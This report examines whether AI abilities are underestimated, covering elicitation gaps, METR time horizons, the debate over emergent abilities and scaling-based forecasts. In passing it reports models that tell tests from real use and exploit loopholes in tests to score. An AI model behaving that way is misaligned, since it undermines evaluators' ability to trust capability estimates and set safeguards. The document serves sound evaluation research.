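# Capability surprises and elicitation gaps: are AI abilities underestimated?

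## What it means to underestimate an AI system's abilities

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. Such models now write software, solve mathematical problems and operate other programs. These abilities come out of training without anyone listing them in advance, and people discover them through tests, which can miss a good deal. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on methods for uncovering hidden abilities, reports numerous cases in which researchers drew out of a model something that earlier work had not shown, sometimes long after the model's release. A capability surprise is an ability that appears earlier, or at a higher level, than anyone predicted or tested for. Such surprises affect how far anyone can trust an estimate of a model's abilities made before release, and whether that estimate is more likely to be too low or too high.

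### From training to a test score

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, describes how developers make a model in stages. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, and often images or sound, through a network of simple numerical units. After each wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, so that later guesses improve. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning may use worked examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm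 rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct. After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

A model's weights define a mathematical function. As the philosophers Harding and Sharadin explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), this function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the list, and the function runs again. The prompt is the text that a user or tester puts at the start of the list. They can ask the same question in many ways, with or without solved examples, and with or without a request to reason step by step. The wording can change the answer a good deal even though the function stays the same.

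A model that outputs only text needs a scaffold to open a web page or run a program. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, built agents in which the model writes a command or a step of reasoning, the scaffold runs the command on a computer, and the output goes back into the prompt for the next step. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its token budget, the limit on how much text it can read and write in one attempt.

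A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for turning the results into a score, often the percentage correct. The tester also has to choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring script, so the score depends on these choices as well as on the model. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt and the scaffold as background conditions, like the lighting in an examination room, but count the rule for what makes an answer correct as part of the benchmark. They admit that the boundary between a model and its background conditions is largely a convention, and that an elaborate scaffold may deserve to count as part of a new model.

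### Capability and the elicitation gap

Roughly, Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They put "try" in quotation marks because they leave open whether a model is an agent at all. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He would make mistakes in a dark room, but he would still have the skill. Similarly, a benchmark records a model's performance, which is different from its competence.

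A more workable definition for measurement is that a capability is what a model can do under a stated set of methods and resources, as opposed to what it did in one particular test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that when researchers don't state how they drew out a model's abilities, their claims about those abilities are really claims about a testing configuration, and that most of the literature makes claims of this kind.

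Elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, gives the standard list of techniques. A tester can write prompts that encourage planning, give the model a command line or internet access, generate many candidate answers and choose the best, place the model in an agent scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another's work. UK AISI estimates that elicitation could help as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and acknowledges that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Two competent teams can therefore get different scores from the same model.

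The elicitation gap is the difference between the score somebody measured and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation:

*gap (methods M, budget B) = best score that any method in M reaches within B − measured score*

The elicitation gap is defined only for a given M and B. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test when asked each question once. With better prompts alone, it reaches 26%, a gap of 6 points. Adding a programming tool and ten attempts per question raises the score to 45%, a gap of 25 points. Fine-tuning the model on a thousand similar problems raises it to 60%, a gap of 40 points. In practice, a team knows only the best score it found, not the best possible within M and B, so a reported gap is normally a minimum. Because M will include the original method, the gap cannot be negative, so it cannot show when the original score overstates the model's ability.

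Fine-tuning makes it difficult to decide how much M should include, because at some point the extra training teaches a skill instead of revealing one. METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators base the choice on what could happen to the model. The target is whatever abilities plausible later improvements are likely to bring within reach, because a thief or an employee might fine-tune the weights, and a large public will try a great many prompts. UK AISI likewise varies its methods with the threat, since malicious users differ in skill and computing resources. The gap is therefore different for an amateur with a chat window than for a state intelligence service.

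### Prediction error and measurement error

People who say that AI abilities are underestimated may mean either of two mistakes. One is a prediction error, which is a mistake about a model that does not exist yet. Suppose three successive models score 20%, 30% and 40% on a test, and each was trained with ten times the computation of the one before. A forecaster extends the line and expects 50% from the fourth, but it scores 75% with the same prompt and tools. The prediction was 25 points too low, even though every measurement may have been perfect. Researchers describe emergent abilities as absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and impossible to extrapolate from the smaller ones. Such abilities would cause prediction errors.

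A measurement error is a mistake about a model that already exists. Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 security puzzles and it solves 24, or 12%. Two months after release, an outside team gives the same model a command line and five attempts at each puzzle, and it solves 94, or 47%. If the developer wanted to know what a user could achieve with that setup, its figure was 35 percentage points too low.

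The two errors call for different remedies, better forecasting for one and better elicitation for the other. They are easy to confuse because testers tend to improve their methods at the same time as developers improve their models. Suppose an old model scored 40% with a bare prompt and its successor scored 75% in a new scaffold. If the old model scores 60% when rerun in the new scaffold, then 20 points of the 35-point difference reflect ability the old model already had, and only 15 reflect the new model's improvement. A forecast based on poorly elicited scores also includes their error.

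### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A model that genuinely completes a task can do that task, but a failure shows only that this attempt, with this prompt and these tools, did not work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of a class of memory bugs. With a new scaffold built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

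AI systems often fail tasks for mundane reasons. METR's guidelines call a failure "spurious" when it has little to do with ability and a small fix would remove it. For example, the agent's code may accidentally cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unspent. Getting a difficult technical concept wrong is a "real" failure, with no obvious fix. METR describes this classification as informed guesswork that it had not tested experimentally. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed question, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could explain the failure.

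Failing a test is some evidence that an AI system lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence when the test is thorough. Suppose a tester thinks it 50% likely that some ability is within reach. If the ability is there, a careless test would find it 40% of the time and a thorough one 95% of the time. After a failure on the careless test, the tester should still put the chance at about 38% (0.30 ÷ 0.80). After a failure on the thorough test, it drops to about 5% (0.025 ÷ 0.525). But the 95% figure is a guess, because Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation came close to the best possible. They do accept that the task is feasible in principle for misuse by people, because testers need only outdo the likely attackers. Shortcomings in evaluation create uncertainty, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, they do not prove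 that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

The word "genuinely" also matters, because a correct answer doesn't always show ability. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has already seen them all with their labels. Similarly, a model's test may be contaminated, meaning that the questions or answers were in its training data or accessible during the test. A model may also cheat by exploiting a loophole to score without doing the task, or a faulty scoring script may accept wrong answers. A model can also be right by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Luck matters less as successes accumulate, which is why METR treats very uneven results on repeated runs of one task (0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten,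 in its example) as a reason to inspect the task.

### Time horizon

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and much of the recent evidence uses time horizons instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, then runs each AI agent six times on every task. It fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success as a function of the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

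A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

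### Why the question matters, and who disagrees

Developers and governments use these numbers to decide whether to release a model and under what safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that arguments that a release is safe often assume that a model which did not show a dangerous ability in testing probably cannot do harm with it. A score that is too low may lead to safeguards that are too weak, while one that is too high may lead a developer to hold back something useful unnecessarily. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a level of ability below the one thought dangerous, because the fine-tuning behind many improvements costs less than 1% of the original training and many people can therefore attempt it after release. Bengio and colleagues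 add that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Barnett and Thiergart, among others, think AI abilities are underestimated. They consider it "extremely likely" that current tests either under-elicit abilities or overlook important threats. UK AISI makes the milder claim that testers who skip elicitation may miss a great deal.

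Some doubters accept that the gap exists but think it is modest once a developer has done its work well. Their best early evidence comes from METR's 2024 experiments. On 195 moderately easy tasks, OpenAI's fine-tuning raised GPT-4 from 5% to 30% in the same simple scaffold, while METR's further efforts brought it only to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR still expected substantial room for improvement. A commenter on *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 because reinforcement learning now draws out most of the abilities that are easy to reach, though perhaps not on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Other doubters think the scores are too generous, and METR's findings also support this view. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped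 substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

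## Sudden jumps in scaling studies, and whether the metric creates them

The claim that AI abilities appear without warning rests largely on scaling studies. In a scaling study, researchers give the same test to several models that differ mainly in size and plot the scores against size. Size can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights) or the amount of arithmetic used in training.

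Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so perfect prediction would mean a loss of zero. As developers add parameters, data and computation together, the average loss falls very regularly along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that scores on particular tasks could nevertheless stay flat across several orders of magnitude of size and then rise sharply. They argued that the two findings are compatible because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, much as daily weather is harder to forecast than the average for a season.

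### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

Ganguli and colleagues took their examples from published results. Every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion version scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write short programs, the share of correct programs rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

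Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and cannot be predicted by extrapolating from them. Most later work uses this definition. The team gathered results that other groups had published rather than training a new family of models. They plotted each model's performance against its training computation and looked for curves that stay near random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it.

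Many of their cases come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. One of its arithmetic tests covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 stayed close to zero on it until about 2 × 10²² training operations (13 billion parameters), and Google's LaMDA until about 10²³ (68 billion). Performance on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian jumped at around the same scale. On MMLU, models from three families trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, and those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The BIG-bench team had built an index of sudden improvement called "breakthroughness". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that identifying chemical elements and detecting figures of speech both ranked high on it.

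The most instructive case for forecasters is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. PaLM kept GPT-3's general design, so GPT-3's developers had mistaken a failure at one size for a limit of the whole approach.

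These plots have weaknesses unrelated to scoring. GPT-3's leap from 8% to 80% spans a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between, so accuracy could have climbed steadily or risen all at once. Each point usually comes from a single training run. Model families also differ in their data and design. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion scored near chance. One team found that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore did not treat the scale at which an ability appears as fixed.

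### How all-or-nothing scoring bends a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the loss. Suppose that it falls with the number of parameters N as a power law:

*loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0*

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right token, so the probability that a model of size N gets one token right is

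*p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)*

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now let the answer be L tokens long and let the scoring rule be exact match, which gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

*exact-match accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L*

A gentler rule, token edit distance, counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside additions and deletions, its expected value is L(1 − p), a straight line in p. For a ten-token answer, the two rules give:

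| Per-token accuracy p | Exact match, p¹⁰ | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer on average and adds about 3 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two errors but adds 32 points. The effect is stronger for longer answers and disappears for one-token answers, where the exact-match score equals per-token accuracy.

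On its own, this produces a steep rise rather than a sudden jump. Suppose that every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, starting from a model with p = 0.5. Exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers would then be 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% for successive models. A study that tested only the first and fourth would report a jump from 0.1% to 42%. Small tests can make the jump look even more abrupt, because a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% will score zero on a hundred questions about nine times in ten.

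Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since their answers can be one token long. A model usually scores a point if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Suppose a model gives the correct option 24% and the most likely wrong option 26%, and a slightly larger model gives them 27% and 25%. The score on that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a continuous score Z changes gradually with scale and the benchmark records only how often Z exceeds some threshold. The average over a whole test will jump only if many of its questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, and will rise gradually if they cross at widely different sizes.

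Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that mishandles a carry in an addition may get several digits wrong together. When errors cluster in the same answers, exact match is higher than p^L, so the formula indicates the shape of the curve but not its exact values.

We can roughly check the GPT-3 figures by treating the answer to a three-digit addition as three tokens, one per digit, with independent errors. This is a simplification, since some sums have four digits and models do not always split numbers this way. Exact-match scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. The first part of the curve looks much less flat in per-digit terms, but accuracy still rises 50 points, from 43% to 93%, across the thirteenfold gap in size.

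Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. They warned that exact-match scoring could make an accumulation of small gains look sudden, and on six BIG-bench tasks they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores had not changed. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because it did not account for improvement in the intermediate steps of a long problem, and because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where nobody expects partial credit. The critics attribute the jumps on classification tasks to the threshold in multiple-choice scoring.

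### Three tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic on the GPT-3 family, where they could collect answers themselves. They had four model sizes available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Exact match showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits, but rescoring the same answers by token edit distance showed steady improvement. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

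They then generated more test questions to check whether the small models' zeros were real. With a large enough test, every model in the family scored above chance, even under exact match, so the original zeros were what this report calls measurement errors. This part of the critique shows that ordinary tests had slightly understated, in absolute terms, what small models could do, although the critique is usually taken as a point against capability surprises.

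For BIG-bench, the researchers mostly had to work from published scores. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any sensible metric, whereas an artefact should follow particular metrics around. To search for jumps, they used an emergence score from the BIG-bench paper:

*emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)*

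The sign is positive when a larger model gets the highest score and a smaller one gets the lowest. A family that scores 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 gets 40 ÷ 10 = 4. One that scores 0, 1, 1, 2 and 40 gets 40 ÷ 1 = 40, because its typical step is much smaller than its total rise. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench prefers, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence by this measure. In a separate list that Wei annotated by hand, more than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice rule.

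The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-bench results use those two metrics. If the metrics are common, they would account for a large share of the jumps even if every jump were real. The critics reply that BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, so real jumps should have shown up under the others too. They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations to search (the paper says about a million, apparently by mistake), and a few will look like jumps by chance.

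BIG-bench did make LaMDA's outputs available, which allowed a more direct check. The researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice rule, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

In the last test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergence in networks that process images, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on one image at a time, but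 abruptly when they had to get a whole set right. These results show that a scoring rule can produce a sudden jump, but they don't establish that scoring rules produced any particular jump in a language model.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" says that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not deny that language models can have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the evidence better supports the paper's wording.

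### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

The LaMDA check depends on the Brier score being a fair measure of ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that the score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither can tell which answer is right. A family of models that moved gradually from the first behavior to the second would improve smoothly only by becoming less overconfident, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress on the task. Du and colleagues applied this baseline to the LaMDA plots and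 concluded that only the largest model beat it. Their reading depends on a guess that the plots divide the score by the number of options.

The loss on the correct answer, which Wei and colleagues used, has a related problem. It can fall because the model has learned what answers on such a test generally look like, and then the loss on wrong answers falls too. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which the losses on right and wrong options fell together for most of training and separated only at the end. A smooth curve, like a jumpy one, may therefore measure something other than the ability being studied.

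Their own experiment plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested copies saved at regular intervals on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese examination, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. They repeated the analysis for the two examinations with two continuous metrics, the probability on the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold stayed in the same place.

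This is the best direct reply to the metric explanation, although it has gaps. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models, but all of them stayed near chance on the four hard benchmarks, so the evidence for what happens beyond the threshold comes from three training runs. They did not repeat the check with a continuous metric on the mathematics problems, where the exact-match argument applies most naturally. The value 2.2 also applies only to their setup, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

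They also found a bend in the curve rather than a leap, since performance "gradually climbs" past the threshold. A change can be unpredictable without being sudden, though much of the debate treats the two as one thing. Someone who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen a flat line at 25% on MMLU, extended it, and been wrong about the next model, even though no score jumped.

Averaging can also create a misleading flat line. Suppose that, as models grow, accuracy on the easy half of a test falls from 60% to 50% while accuracy on the hard half rises from 20% to 30%. The average stays at 40%. If both halves then improve, performance will seem to jump suddenly. Berti and colleagues report that opposing trends on easier and harder questions can offset each other in this way and make performance look stagnant. Splitting the results by difficulty would reveal these trends, but changing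 the metric might not.

More recent work has looked for sharp changes in quantities that have no scoring threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics of small models' text, including word length and vocabulary, though these don't directly measure the abilities that people worry about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. However, a transition within one training run is weaker evidence about the next model than it may seem, because a network can acquire a skill abruptly in the middle of training while the finished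 models still improve evenly with size.

### Luck in training

Nearly all the curves discussed so far have one training run at each size. A run begins with random weights and takes its examples in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to see how much the choice of seed matters.

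In their main task, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs generalised well, others failed, and few fell in between. With the same data and training settings, scores jumped as model size increased for some random seeds and rose almost in a straight line for others. The most common result switched from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, as did their average score.

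In an invented example, a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score over many runs would rise smoothly, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But a laboratory that trained one model per size could easily see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and would report an emergent ability at the third size. With different luck, it would have reported one at the second size.

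The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The runs had ended up with different abilities, which counts against the view that a better metric will always smooth out a jump. The results also count against the idea that an ability switches on at one size. Successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, in models with three layers, or with two of the parallel units called attention heads in each layer, but the typical run began to succeed only in larger models. A single failed run can therefore lead a researcher to overestimate the minimum size for an ability.

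For a more realistic test, the researchers started with a finished model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, because training a large model hundreds of times would cost far too much. They randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on a mix of news and MMLU questions, with 80 different random starts. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the guessing level of 25%. With more than 20%, all of them were around or above that level. A version three times as large did so reliably with 10%. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results formed a single cluster (p < 0.001).

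All 80 copies shared most of their weights, so the experiment only imitates independent training. Its result is also in some tension with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score alike. Neither team has shown what happens across many full training runs of a large model, which only the biggest developers could afford.

### What it is that emerges

The near-zero group in the Qwen experiment did worse than random guessing. Those copies had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format, and a model that fails to produce a valid letter gets no credit for anything else it may have retained. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement on such tests largely to learning the format. A flat line at the bottom of a scaling plot may therefore reflect both what METR calls spurious failures and a real lack of knowledge.

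Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that many of the reported cases are explained by in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In their view, the models have not acquired a separate new skill for each test. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise notes that some of these abilities are combinations of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning. Most of the 2022 plots used prompts with examples, so they don't show whether a model has become good at arithmetic or at following examples of arithmetic.

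If this is right, dozens of apparently separate surprises may come from one general skill at following examples. Forecasters could then track that skill as models grow. This would be less reassuring for people responsible for safety, because the skill would extend to tasks nobody has thought to test. It also wouldn't mean the scores were unreal, since a model that can do sums only after seeing two solved examples can still do sums.

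Some researchers think the whole dispute focuses on the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues adopt a standard from complexity science, under which an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact mechanism inside the network explains it. By that standard, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue remain untested. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also argues that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence, which he finds in the collective behaviour of many simple units, as in physics or chemistry. These are reasonable uses of the word, but they do not help much with the practical problem of forecasting, because a model could develop a new internal mechanism and still improve as predicted, or exceed every forecast without one.

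### Smooth progress and all-or-nothing risks

Given the metric critique, a curve that rests on exact match, a handful of model sizes and one run at each size is no longer good evidence of a discontinuity, and a large share of the original claims rest on such curves. Du et al. and Zhao et al. have shown that some thresholds still appear under better measurement, but only for a few benchmarks and mostly with small models. Nobody has rechecked the full set of claimed jumps in this way.

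The critique does not show that the abilities were absent, or that anyone predicted the improvement. GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters could add three-digit numbers and its smaller versions mostly could not, and rescoring the answers does not change that. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly predicted how a different scoring rule would alter the curves of existing models, which is different from predicting how a future model will score. Wei and colleagues had said that their own loss analysis did not let them predict the scale at which an ability would appear. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the critique had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

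Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people care about. Partial credit is sensible for a student's homework, but if a computer intrusion needs ten steps in a row to succeed, nine good steps may achieve nothing, so the all-or-nothing score describes the danger. The table above applies here with steps in place of tokens. A model that goes from 70% to 90% reliability on each step goes from a 3% to a 35% chance of completing the intrusion. The people responsible for the target would be right to call that sudden, even if the underlying trend is smooth.

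Even the 3% could mislead them. An attacker who can make fifty independent attempts has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. So a low exact-match score gives little reassurance when attempts are easy to repeat and a success is easy to recognise.

Researchers can extrapolate a smooth underlying trend, and they have built methods that use such trends to predict later scores from smaller models. But the exponent that creates the apparent jump also magnifies any error in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get each of ten steps right 90% of the time, give or take three percentage points. The forecast for the complete task then ranges from 25% to 48%. For a task of fifty steps, the same uncertainty produces a range from about 0.1% to 2.7%, a nearly thirtyfold difference.

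## How well predictions of AI abilities have matched results

A developer can extrapolate a planned model's abilities from smaller models it has already trained. Outside forecasters rely on published results, trends and judgement. Extrapolation predicts training loss well but test scores much less reliably, and forecasters have made both large overestimates and large underestimates.

### From training loss to a task score

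An extrapolation usually has two steps. The first fits a curve to the losses of small models and reads off the expected loss of the large one. The second converts that loss into a score, using a curve fitted to models that already exist:

*predicted loss L(C) = aC^(−b) + c*

*predicted score = g(L)*

Here C is the training computation, c is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and g is typically an S-shaped curve that runs from the guessing level up to a ceiling. Most of the difficulty comes from estimating g, because if every small model scores at the guessing level, the data contain almost no information about where scores start to rise, and many different curves fit equally well.

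OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known advance prediction. From models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code. It also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the computation. Instead of extrapolating the percentage of problems solved, OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

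*−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)*

On this scale, going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred counts as much as going from one in ten to succeeding every time. This makes small models' progress visible long before they solve a problem reliably.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. It said the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. But a capability surprise would be most likely on the excluded problems, which small models hardly ever solved. OpenAI also reported results on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out. Among earlier models,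 larger ones had done worse on this task, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Few people outside the large developers can train a series of progressively larger models, as OpenAI did. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used the scores of about a hundred public models on standard benchmarks. Three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. Within each model family, ability on these dimensions rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, although some families gained more ability from the same amount of computation. An S-shaped curve then linked the dimensions to performance on harder tasks. By fitting the curve only to weaker models, Ruan and colleagues predicted how stronger ones would score on several tasks that others had called emergent. They also predicted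 GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

That last prediction requires the new model's scores on the simpler tests, so it is less useful to forecasters who don't have access to the model than to people who can test it. It also depends on performance on simple and hard tasks having the same relation in future models, which a new training method could change.

### Why the second step fails

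Performance on multiple-choice tests is especially hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve such benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely models' results correlated with training computation at each stage of scoring. The correlation was strong for the log-probability of the correct answer. It weakened when they converted this to a probability, weakened again when they compared the correct answer with the other options, and was weakest for accuracy.

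Accuracy is hard to predict largely because it depends on how the correct option compares with the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 2%, and the others 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. (The remaining probability goes to text that isn't an option.) It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 4%, but gives one tempting wrong option 5% and the others 0.5% each. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the score has fallen from 1 to 0. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option. The researchers think such forecasts may be possible, but they did not produce a working method for new models.

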